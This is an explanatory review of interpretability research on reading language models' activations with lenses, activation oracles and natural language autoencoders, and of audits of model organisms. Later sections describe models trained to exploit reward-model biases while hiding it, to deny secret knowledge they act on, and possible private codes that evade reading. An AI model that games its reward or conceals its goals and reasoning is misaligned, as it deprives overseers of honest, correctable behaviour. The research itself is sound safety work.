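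The J-lens also counts effects on words later in the text. When a model reads the name Michael Jordan, it may retrieve "basketball" before anyone has asked about a sport. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to these later positions. According to the review, a Jacobian works better here than a fitted prediction because a fitted prediction picks up whatever usually follows from a concept, including the results of later computation. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change to the model's activations, which is too small to set off much of that computation.

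Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than any other lens did on all six sets, though only modestly higher than the logit lens on two. On the Gemma prompt about webs, "spiders" appeared in the J-lens list at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers before it appeared in the logit lens list.

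### Counting to five

In one demonstration, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model only counted to five. In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens gave mostly noise. In the middle layers, it gave words for counting, along with "halfway" and "done". "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also ranked near the top. In the last few layers, the J-lens switched to giving the next token of the output.

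"Halfway" and "done" are the most informative of these words, because they appear in neither the prompt nor the output and suggest that the model was tracking its progress. "Consciousness" is weaker evidence because the model was prompted to introspect, so its activations may represent that topic even if it did not examine itself. The researchers also chose which words to track from a ranking of the whole vocabulary.

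Arithmetic gives a stricter test because the steps are known in advance. Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The J-lens ranked 21 highest about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 slightly later, and 49 only at the end.

### Swapping one word for another

As with a probe, a word that the lens finds may play no part in the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues edited the activations to check. Each token has its own direction at each layer, which they call a J-lens vector (a row of $W_U J_l$). To exchange two concepts, they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, worked out how much of each the activation contained, $c = V^{+}h$, and swapped the two amounts:

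$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

$V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, recovers the amounts even if the vectors overlap, and $\sigma$ swaps the amounts. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edit subtracts 2.5 units of "spider", adds 2.5 of "ant", and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the swap from "spider" to "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, the swap produced the answer for the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

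If the "spider" vector changes the answer directly because it contains some of "8", then swapping "spider" for "ant" should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. The review considers a related possibility, that a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without ever working out "France" as a separate step. Swapping "France" should then work about as well as swapping "Paris". This was true on some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, the open model on which the reviewer's team repeated the experiments, but not in Sonnet 4.5. The case for a separate step is therefore stronger for Sonnet 4.5 than for Qwen.

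A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Such swaps were less reliable across countries, months, animals and number words, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the edit was twice as strong. Most failures occurred where the original word had been weak in the activation. Number words did worst, so the model may handle small numbers in some other format.

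In another example, Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". The lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme. Swapping it for "light" changed the end of the next line from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word also influenced the word before it.

### A small part with a large effect

Many different mixtures of J-lens vectors can reproduce the same activation, because the vocabulary contains more of these vectors than an activation has dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for the best approximation that uses only a few vectors, each in a positive amount. They call the set of all such mixtures the J-space. The approximation is the activation's J-space part, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

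They then built concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations from relevant prompts, and split each vector into these two parts. In one test, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and named it. A swap succeeded in this test if the new item became one of the model's five most likely outputs. In a test on two-step questions, the new answer had to become the most likely output.

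| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space amounts held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variation in the concept vectors for the naming test and about 10–15% for the two-step questions. Its influence on naming follows partly from how the lens is built, since the lens selects directions that affect what the model says. The two-step result is more surprising, because the model never writes the concept that the researchers swapped.

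The J-lens helps explain when a model can report an unspoken concept. Gurnee and colleagues adapted Lindsey's test of injected thoughts by adding a single J-lens vector while the model read the user's question. When they added the vector for "lightning", Sonnet 4.5 reported detecting a thought about lightning, and across 100 concepts it named the right one in most trials. The rest of a concept vector, without its J-lens component, produced few such reports, even at much higher strengths.

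### Holding a concept while copying

Researchers can also ask a model to hold something in mind while it writes about something else. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 copy out a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly", and told it to think about citrus fruits as it wrote. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. When they told it to work out $3^2 - 2$ instead, "nine" appeared in the J-lens readout, followed by "seven" in later layers.

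The target almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt didn't mention it. When the model was told to think about the target, it appeared in a substantial share of trials, and generally more often in larger models. But naming the target without any instruction worked nearly as well for both categories and arithmetic, so much of the effect is priming rather than control. There is better evidence of control from trials where the model was told that the target was irrelevant, because the target then appeared much less often than when it was only named. Telling the model not to think about the target had little effect.

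### Removing the whole set

If unspoken reasoning depends on these vectors, removing them should impair it. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors from Sonnet 4.5's activations at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the vector for any token among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would not simply prevent the model from writing its answer.

In the strongest version of the edit, which covered the most layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Scores barely changed on MMLU, sentiment classification, judging whether sentences were grammatical, and finding answers in a passage. The model also remained fluent, and the edit disturbed most next-word predictions in ordinary text much less than answers to the two-step questions.

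*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) summarizes this by saying that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That summary doesn't fully fit the results, because translation and trivia recall also fell well below the level of an unaltered Haiku 4.5, though neither obviously requires a chain of reasoning. Many of the tasks on which performance held up require only choosing between options or copying a phrase from a passage, while many of those on which it dropped require the model to produce new text.

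The mathematics results fit the idea of unspoken steps better. On GSM8K, removing the vectors hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much more when it had to answer immediately than when it could write out its reasoning. Apparently, the model can write down a step that it would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

A more targeted experiment shows that a model can use the same information in two ways. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal representations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, so the appearance of a word does not establish that the model is using it for the task.

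### The comparison with a global workspace

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain which information people can report and reason about. In that theory, many specialized processes run in parallel, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared channel that the other processes can read. The J-space is also small, and other parts of the model read from it unusually widely, but a standard forward pass lacks the feedback loops that the theory describes in the brain. *J-Space* takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. It recounts an invited commentary in which the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache consider the result strong evidence for the kind of availability their theory describes. The review is more cautious about the analogy, and its case for the lens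 as a tool does not depend on the comparison.

### What the lens leaves out

The J-lens can name only concepts that fit in one token. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so a reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that stopped just before the word would appear, and the researchers averaged the model's activations at the stopping points. They then adjusted the averages to emphasize what distinguished each word from the others. Swapping the resulting vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes jumps ahead to the answer.

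A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could be parts of a calculation or just words on the same topic. Some lists make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what the same number of random vectors would explain. *J-Space* points out that this does not mean 10% of the model's information or of its dimensions. The figure also depends on how many vectors the approximation may use. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow up to 25, roughly the number at which the next J-lens vector helps no more than a random one. They call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" and use 10, 16 or 25 in different experiments. The limit makes the J-space measurable but may not match any boundary in the model itself.

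These gaps matter most when the lens shows nothing suspicious, because a model might carry out a well-practised behaviour without using the J-space, or represent a plan in terms that have no single-token name. According to the review, the lens is clearly useful for suggesting what a model might be doing, but less useful for confirming it. The review also raises a concern about experiments that remove words such as "fake" and then sample long responses, as one of Anthropic's safety tests did. The edit may simply stop the model from writing those words, which changes the rest of the response.

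### Reproductions and repairs

The reviewer's team reproduced the broad findings on Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 passages instead of a thousand. They also found that at ambiguous points, such as the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Steering against these tokens made the model worse at identifying the kind of text it was processing. The team calls the result preliminary.

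*J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. But the main test was how well each lens predicted the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues had already found the J-lens worst at that. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, which is harder to dismiss, although neither test looked for unspoken steps. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on it. *The Jacobian lens* reports that the J-lens did better than the logit lens on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, but neither revealed much on the hardest tasks.

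Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the noise in the early layers came from the model or from the lens. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides evidence that at least some of it comes from the lens. Computing a Jacobian means working backwards through the layers, and errors can build up in the process. The R-lens simplifies this calculation, for example by treating the normalization factor as a constant, without changing the model's forward pass. Given "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2 on the word "sushi", while the J-lens found it at layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never found it there.

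These early words also affect the answers. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the unspoken concept generally reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction. The R-lens's advantage was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and absent on the smallest models tested. Most concepts that the R-lens finds early later appear in the J-lens too, so the R-lens is mainly useful for tracking when a step occurs.

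Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described the J++ lens, which deals with another source of noise. The original average gives every position equal weight, including positions whose Jacobians are very noisy. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and combines the groups with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad ones. It also uses the R-lens calculation and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it found unspoken steps more reliably than either earlier lens, though they present the work as preliminary. Its output is still a ranked list of tokens, which doesn't show how the tokens relate to each other.

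## Can activations be translated into sentences, and are the translations true?

Unlike a lens's list of words, a sentence can state how concepts are connected. Researchers get such sentences by giving an activation to a language model and having it write a description. But language models write fluently about almost anything, so a description can be plausible but false.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

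Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, can translate activations into text without any training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers run the model they are studying, called the target, on some text and save its activation at the last token. They then run a model on a short prompt such as "The name of the city is", replace the activation at one position with the saved one, and let the model continue. If the saved activation represented Paris, the model may write "Paris". If the second model is not the target itself, the researchers must first fit a formula that converts one model's activations into the other's. Researchers usually score Patchscopes generously, inserting the activation at every layer in turn and counting a success if any output contains the right answer.

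LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations, which requires questions with known answers. Pan and colleagues created a dataset of these by giving a chat model instructions. For example, they might instruct it to bring up quantum mechanics, take activations from the conversation that follows, and ask how the assistant will engage the user. They know the answer from the instruction.

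Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on a wider mix of tasks. An activation oracle is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the target model that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the formula for placing them. With $h$ for the target's activation and $r$ for the oracle's own activation at a placeholder token near the start of its layers, the new value is

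$$r' = r + \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

This scales $h$ to the same length as $r$, so neither swamps the other.

The training set has about a million examples, according to *current activation oracles are hard to use*. About 60,000 are question-and-answer pairs, 300,000 ask the oracle to recover a system prompt (the developer's instructions to a model), and 600,000 ask for words just before or after a given position. All the answers come from text that the researchers already have. They have no correct answers for what a model concluded but did not write down, so an oracle can report such conclusions only if its training generalizes to them.

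An oracle can sometimes recover information that a model does not state. Anthropic's *activation oracles* describes a model trained to play Taboo, in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it, and an oracle that could name the word from the model's activations. But the oracle's training also rewards a shortcut that *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls "text inversion". Most of the training tasks ask for nearby words, so an oracle can work out roughly what the text was and answer from that, as any reader of the text could.

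### A round trip through text

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs no questions or answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

Both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which one activation takes the place of a special token, and it writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned formula converts its activation at the last token into a guess at the original. With $h$ for the original activation and $z$ for the description, training minimizes the average squared distance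 between the original and the guess:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\Big[\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where AV is the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a "warm start". They cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 write a summary listing the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary.

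Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each one earns the reward

$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2.$$

If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the first and less likely to produce the third. At the same time, ordinary supervised training brings the reconstructor's guesses closer to the original activations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its starting point.

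The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\big[\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2\big]}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The warm start typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for the autoencoders in the study.

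The method requires a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer also writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so describing every position becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Good reconstructions from bad descriptions

Nothing in the loss compares the description with the truth. Suppose a verbalizer always wrote "rewarded" where it should write "punished", and the reverse, and its reconstructor had learned to undo the swap. With $\sigma$ for the swap, the new pair would rebuild every activation exactly as well as before:

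$$\text{AR}\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(\text{AV}(h)))\big) = \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h)).$$

But anyone reading the descriptions would take these claims to mean the opposite. Denamganaï proves that, in general, no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the same point philosophically in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

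The loss doesn't require readable text either. In early runs without the warm start, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizers produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. Denamganaï cites an experiment that warm-started an autoencoder on implausible claims instead of sensible summaries. This autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard version, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. The sensible tone of the usual descriptions therefore comes in large part from the warm start and is poor evidence that they are true.

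Better reconstruction can still come with more informative text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions from three Claude autoencoders became more useful on their tests as the FVE rose. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders for the open model Qwen3-8B and found that all their test scores rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a book was written. This is probably because a description has limited space, and training fills it with whatever helps the reconstructor most.

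### Editing the description to change the model

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should show how to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's description of Claude Opus 4.6 referred repeatedly to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference, $\Delta$, as a direction for steering the model at the line break:

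$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

When the steering strength $\alpha$ was high enough, Opus 4.6 stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit might only have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of one activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became much more common, and steering with a random vector had less effect. However, the model's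 choice between odd and even depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

Both edits test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. A reconstructor that distinguishes rabbits from mice could produce a useful direction from many sentences about rabbits, including false ones. Better evidence for the claim about the rabbit comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who had already found the same plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph.

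The researchers also checked whether the verbalizer was encoding hidden information in its wording, as Lanham and colleagues had done for chains of thought. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but that also removes content. Denamganaï tested for private codes by giving descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. For a Qwen model, this new reconstructor distinguished true accounts from false ones as well as the original did. For a Gemma model, the original reconstructor did better on some tests, so it and the verbalizer had apparently developed some private conventions.

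### What the descriptions get wrong

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the target was reading. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from the carrot couplet, where a description claimed that the text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Denamganaï quotes another evaluation in which "nearly every NLA readout" contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

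False claims often have the right theme but the wrong details. In one example from Bazzani and Mossing, the passage describes an event where a Korean language programme gives out Cornell gift cards. The verbalizer correctly mentioned Korean, a university and an effort to raise awareness, but it placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check individual claims, and it rated claims about a text's theme as true more often than claims about names or quotations.

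When the researchers ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred at several positions were also more likely to be true. This makes sense if the verbalizer invents new details each time, but neighbouring activations are similar, so it could also repeat a mistake. Deleting a true claim tended to hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

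All these checks use claims about the input, because anyone can compare those with the text, unlike claims about the model's thinking such as "the model suspects a trick". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues assume that claims about the model's thinking follow a similar pattern, so they read the descriptions for themes and seek confirmation from other methods.

More training doesn't remove the errors. In Anthropic's autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased during training in autoencoders for three families of open models. They slowed the increase by changing the training goal from rebuilding a single activation to distinguishing between ranges of possible activations.

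Bazzani and Mossing instead used a judge to reward the verbalizer for true claims and penalize it for false ones. Doing this in the last 50 rounds made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the judge from the beginning, the verbalizer learned to be vague. It described the Korean event as an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is hard to fault but gives little information. The reward also covers only what the judge can check, so a verbalizer might become more accurate about the text but not about the model's thinking.

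### Asking a question instead

An oracle can answer a researcher's specific question, while an autoencoder's description may never mention the subject. But the question's wording can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes because the idea is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to an unprompted description that mentions Russian.

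They also trained their own oracles and found that simple changes to a question's wording moved test scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. They trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports similar faults in the publicly released Qwen3 oracles, whose answers are often too vague to be proved wrong and contain confident fabrications when the questions push for specifics. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from training on text the target model generated and on tasks that an oracle cannot solve by text inversion.

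Oracles can also fail to report what they have read. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026), using versions of Qwen3-8B trained to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". An oracle trained on activations from the "leaf" model was worse at finding "leaf" than one trained on the original Qwen3-8B. On models trained only to give hints without revealing the word, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret did so 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret did so 35% of the time.

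The information was still there, since a probe could detect the word inside the oracle. Perhaps the oracle had learned to ignore a concept that was present throughout its training but seldom relevant to the answer. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences were smaller for those models. Still, an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the target isn't representing it, especially if the oracle was trained on that target.

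### Looking for unfaithful reasoning

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to detect unfaithful reasoning automatically from words read from activations. Their system, VERITAS, reads these words with the Jacobian lens. They took pairs of chains of thought on the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and divided each chain into five stages. At every layer and stage, they averaged the difference in activations between the faithful and unfaithful chains, then found the five words whose lens directions best matched that average. A simple classifier then classified new chains of thought by how strongly their activations matched these words and how the matches changed across layers and stages.

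Across five datasets, VERITAS averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy using activations from Qwen3-4B and 73.7% using activations from Llama-3.1-8B, while the best competing method scored 65.5% and 64.4%. Balanced accuracy averages a detector's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful cases, so guessing scores 50%. VERITAS scored highest on a set of hint tests, at about 85% to 88%, and lowest on biomedical questions, at 62% to 64%.

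But Wang and colleagues recorded the activations of Qwen3 and Llama as they processed finished chains of thought, most of which other models had written. VERITAS therefore cannot be observing the computation that produced the original answers, and must be detecting something that is evident from the text. A good text classifier might do as well. The comparison included language models as judges, but these had only seven or eight billion parameters and no training on the labelled examples. The words also explain little. Those most associated with faithful reasoning on the hint tests included "text", "provided" and "assess".

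### Compared with simply reading the text

A description of an activation is useful only if it gives researchers information they could not get more easily from the transcript. Li and colleagues applied this test to Patchscopes and a model trained on LatentQA, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. For comparison, they gave the answering model the original text instead of activations.

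| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The text only | 64% | 68% |
| Activations from every token (LatentQA) | 64% | 61% |
| A single activation (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |

The activations gave no advantage overall, but these questions were a poor test because the answering model already knew the facts and only needed to work out which country the text was about.

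Li and colleagues therefore trained a target model on facts about invented people and gave its activations to verbalizers that had not been trained on those facts. When both the names and the attributes were made up, accuracy was zero. They then reversed the setup, so that only the verbalizer had been trained on the facts. It answered correctly in 12% to 50% of cases, depending on the method and the question. These answers came from the verbalizer's own training, since the target had not learned the facts.

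Denamganaï tested newer tools on conversations with chatbots. Each test contained one true account of a conversation and several rivals with one or two details changed. A judge ranked the accounts using either the transcript or a description of an activation. To allow for accounts that looked true on their own, the score measured how far the judge rose above its result with mismatched evidence:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{score}_{\text{mismatched}}}{1-\text{score}_{\text{mismatched}}}.$$

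With the transcript, the judge gained 92% to 100%. With an autoencoder's descriptions, it gained 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model. With an oracle's answers, it gained 19%, although the oracle received only a general request, not specific questions about the accounts.

The transcript was bound to do better in this comparison because every detail can be checked against it. A fairer test is whether a hint caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both models. But the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges reading them recovered little of what the probe had found. Bazzani and Mossing's autoencoders also stopped improving early on a similar test, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would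 have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe results make that explanation less likely, at least for those two models, and suggest that the information is lost when activations are translated into words.

Bazzani and Mossing did find cases where Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the document itself. The tasks were to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author, and the result held for almost every wording of the question. The verbalizer may therefore have recovered knowledge that Qwen3-8B could not readily use when asked. It may also have learned some of this skill from the warm-start summaries, which a stronger Claude model wrote. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the document, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either input, so someone who only wanted to know about the author would do better to ask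 a stronger model.

The broadest test used behaviour that nobody had planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising responses and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program with parameters named "max" and "min", claiming that the result could be at most 9 when it could be 11. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such edits would change the model's behaviour. It always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also consult an oracle, an autoencoder or a tool that lists active features.

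None of the tools helped. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004 across all settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same overall result. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. When an edit did change behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

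Karvonen and colleagues note that the same kinds of tools have helped investigators find traits that researchers had trained into a model. Such training often leaves a concept in the activations that isn't in the prompt, so an investigator can notice that it doesn't belong. But when Gemma misreads a program because of the names "max" and "min", those names are already in the prompt, so a description that mentions them doesn't show that they caused the mistake.

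## Which methods find a secret that researchers have planted?

When an investigator examines an ordinary model and finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the method may have missed it. Researchers therefore test methods on model organisms, which are models they train to have a known hidden trait, and count how often each method finds the trait.

A useful model organism has to act on its secret and keep it hidden. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that newly trained models often revealed their secrets when asked directly, which would make almost any method look effective. Researchers therefore add a second round of training that teaches the models not to disclose them.

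### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it predicted would score highly with its reward model, the model that grades answers during training. The training text included invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford paper. This paper supposedly showed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

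Four teams who did not know the secret then investigated the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success at this task in earlier work relied crucially on access to the training data. A team that can search the training text may find the invented paper itself, so the teams' result is weak evidence that anyone can read such a secret from a model's activations.

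People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced them with automated agents, some of which had a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break an activation down into a few features from a large dictionary. Those agents could succeed when the autoencoder had trained on the same data as the model, but they failed when its training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

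### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences. They trained these autoencoders and a sparse autoencoder only on generic text. As the auditor, they used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, because that model did not know about the original game. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the audited model knew its habits were documented biases of reward models.

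Anthropic reports that, without training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time when it had a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time when it didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the autoencoder on the response and found the phrase "known reward model biases" in the resulting descriptions. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably improve the agent's win rate in any set-up. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected chocolate to the model's other habits.

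The natural language autoencoders did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent found, either. They mainly helped to connect a habit to its cause.

Some of their advantage came from the set-up. The autoencoder starts as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information about the invented paper. This is legitimate, because an auditor of a real model could do the same, but the sparse autoencoder did not have this advantage. The choice of layer is a bigger problem, because someone auditing a model with an unknown secret would not know which layer to choose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research on this same secret had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual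 biases but not reward models.

A success rate of 13% is also of limited use to an investigator who doesn't already know the answer. If ten audits succeeded independently at that rate, there would be a 75% chance that at least one found the cause, but the investigator would still have to work out which report, if any, was right.

Agents unexpectedly did better with only the first-stage training text, which contained the invented documents, than with all the training data. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected a fault to come from there. With only the first stage, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder raised the success rate when agents had all the data, but not when they had only the first stage.

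### A word, an instruction and a gender

A secret can also be a single fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The first gives hints about a secret word such as "gold", as in the game Taboo. The second obeys an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish, but will not reveal what the instruction says. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but claims not to know the user's gender.

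A smaller model then tried to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one method. It was told what kind of secret to look for, which makes the task much easier than a real audit. It had one guess when the secret was a word or a gender, and five when it was an instruction.

Two of the internal methods were the logit lens and a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder finds many features in any text, and some of them are active almost everywhere. Cywiński and colleagues therefore ranked them by

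$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

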